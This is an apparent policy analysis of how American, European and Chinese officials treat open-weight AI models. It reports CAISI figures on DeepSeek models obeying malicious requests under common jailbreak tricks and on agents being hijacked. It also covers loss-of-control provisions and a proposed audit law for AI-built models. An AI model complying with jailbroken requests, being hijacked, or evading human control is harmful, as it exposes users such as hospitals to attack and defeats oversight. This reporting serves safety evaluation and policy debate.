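American models could still be safer for honest users. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on two leading closed models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness itself doesn't make a model easy to hijack. The added safety would matter to a hospital whose agent reads emails from strangers, but much less to a criminal, who can retrain either country's model to stop refusing.

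A fixed schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. If startups expected a model in March and the laboratory's legal protection depended on publishing it, failing the model in February would hurt both. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a laboratory keep its protection when a model failed, unless the laboratory had made it fail on purpose. Congress would also have to limit the safe harbour to security, because companies that meet to discuss distillation could also discuss prices.

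### Where loss of control appears

Officials have written about loss of control, but mostly in documents or passages that don't decide what happens to open weights.

| Official text | What weighed most | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Misuse, competition, research | Biden's order covered models that might evade human control, but the advice rested mainly on other risks |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Rivalry with China, wider use of AI | A separate passage supports research on controlling AI |
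| EU AI Act, 2024, and its code of practice, 2025 | Innovation, large-scale harm | The code names it as one of four main systemic risks |
| White House testing framework, 2026 | Hacking | Not among the reported grounds for testing |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, 2026 | Competition with China, data security, weapons | Not among the risks its sponsor lists |
| House report, November 2026 | Dependence on China, copying, hacking | Not the subject of any of the five main findings |
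| China's open-source policy | Industry and international influence | A separate, non-binding safety framework from 2025 includes preventing it as a principle |

The European code goes furthest. A developer that follows it has to assess four risks before releasing a model, whether or not it plans to publish the weights: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but assessing systemic risks is a legal duty.

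In the United States, Hedlin complained in September that the question of what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention, even as AI safety dominated the news. American officials often talk about superintelligence as a prize. The chairmen of the two House committees write of America "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing copies it. The government's testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The usual argument in Washington is about which country will build superintelligence first, and in that argument American open models count as an asset and Chinese ones as a threat.

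One bill more directly addresses the fear of an out-of-control superintelligence. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues say her version would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. Such a law could reveal whether AI research was speeding up inside a large company, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone improving a downloaded model on rented computers.
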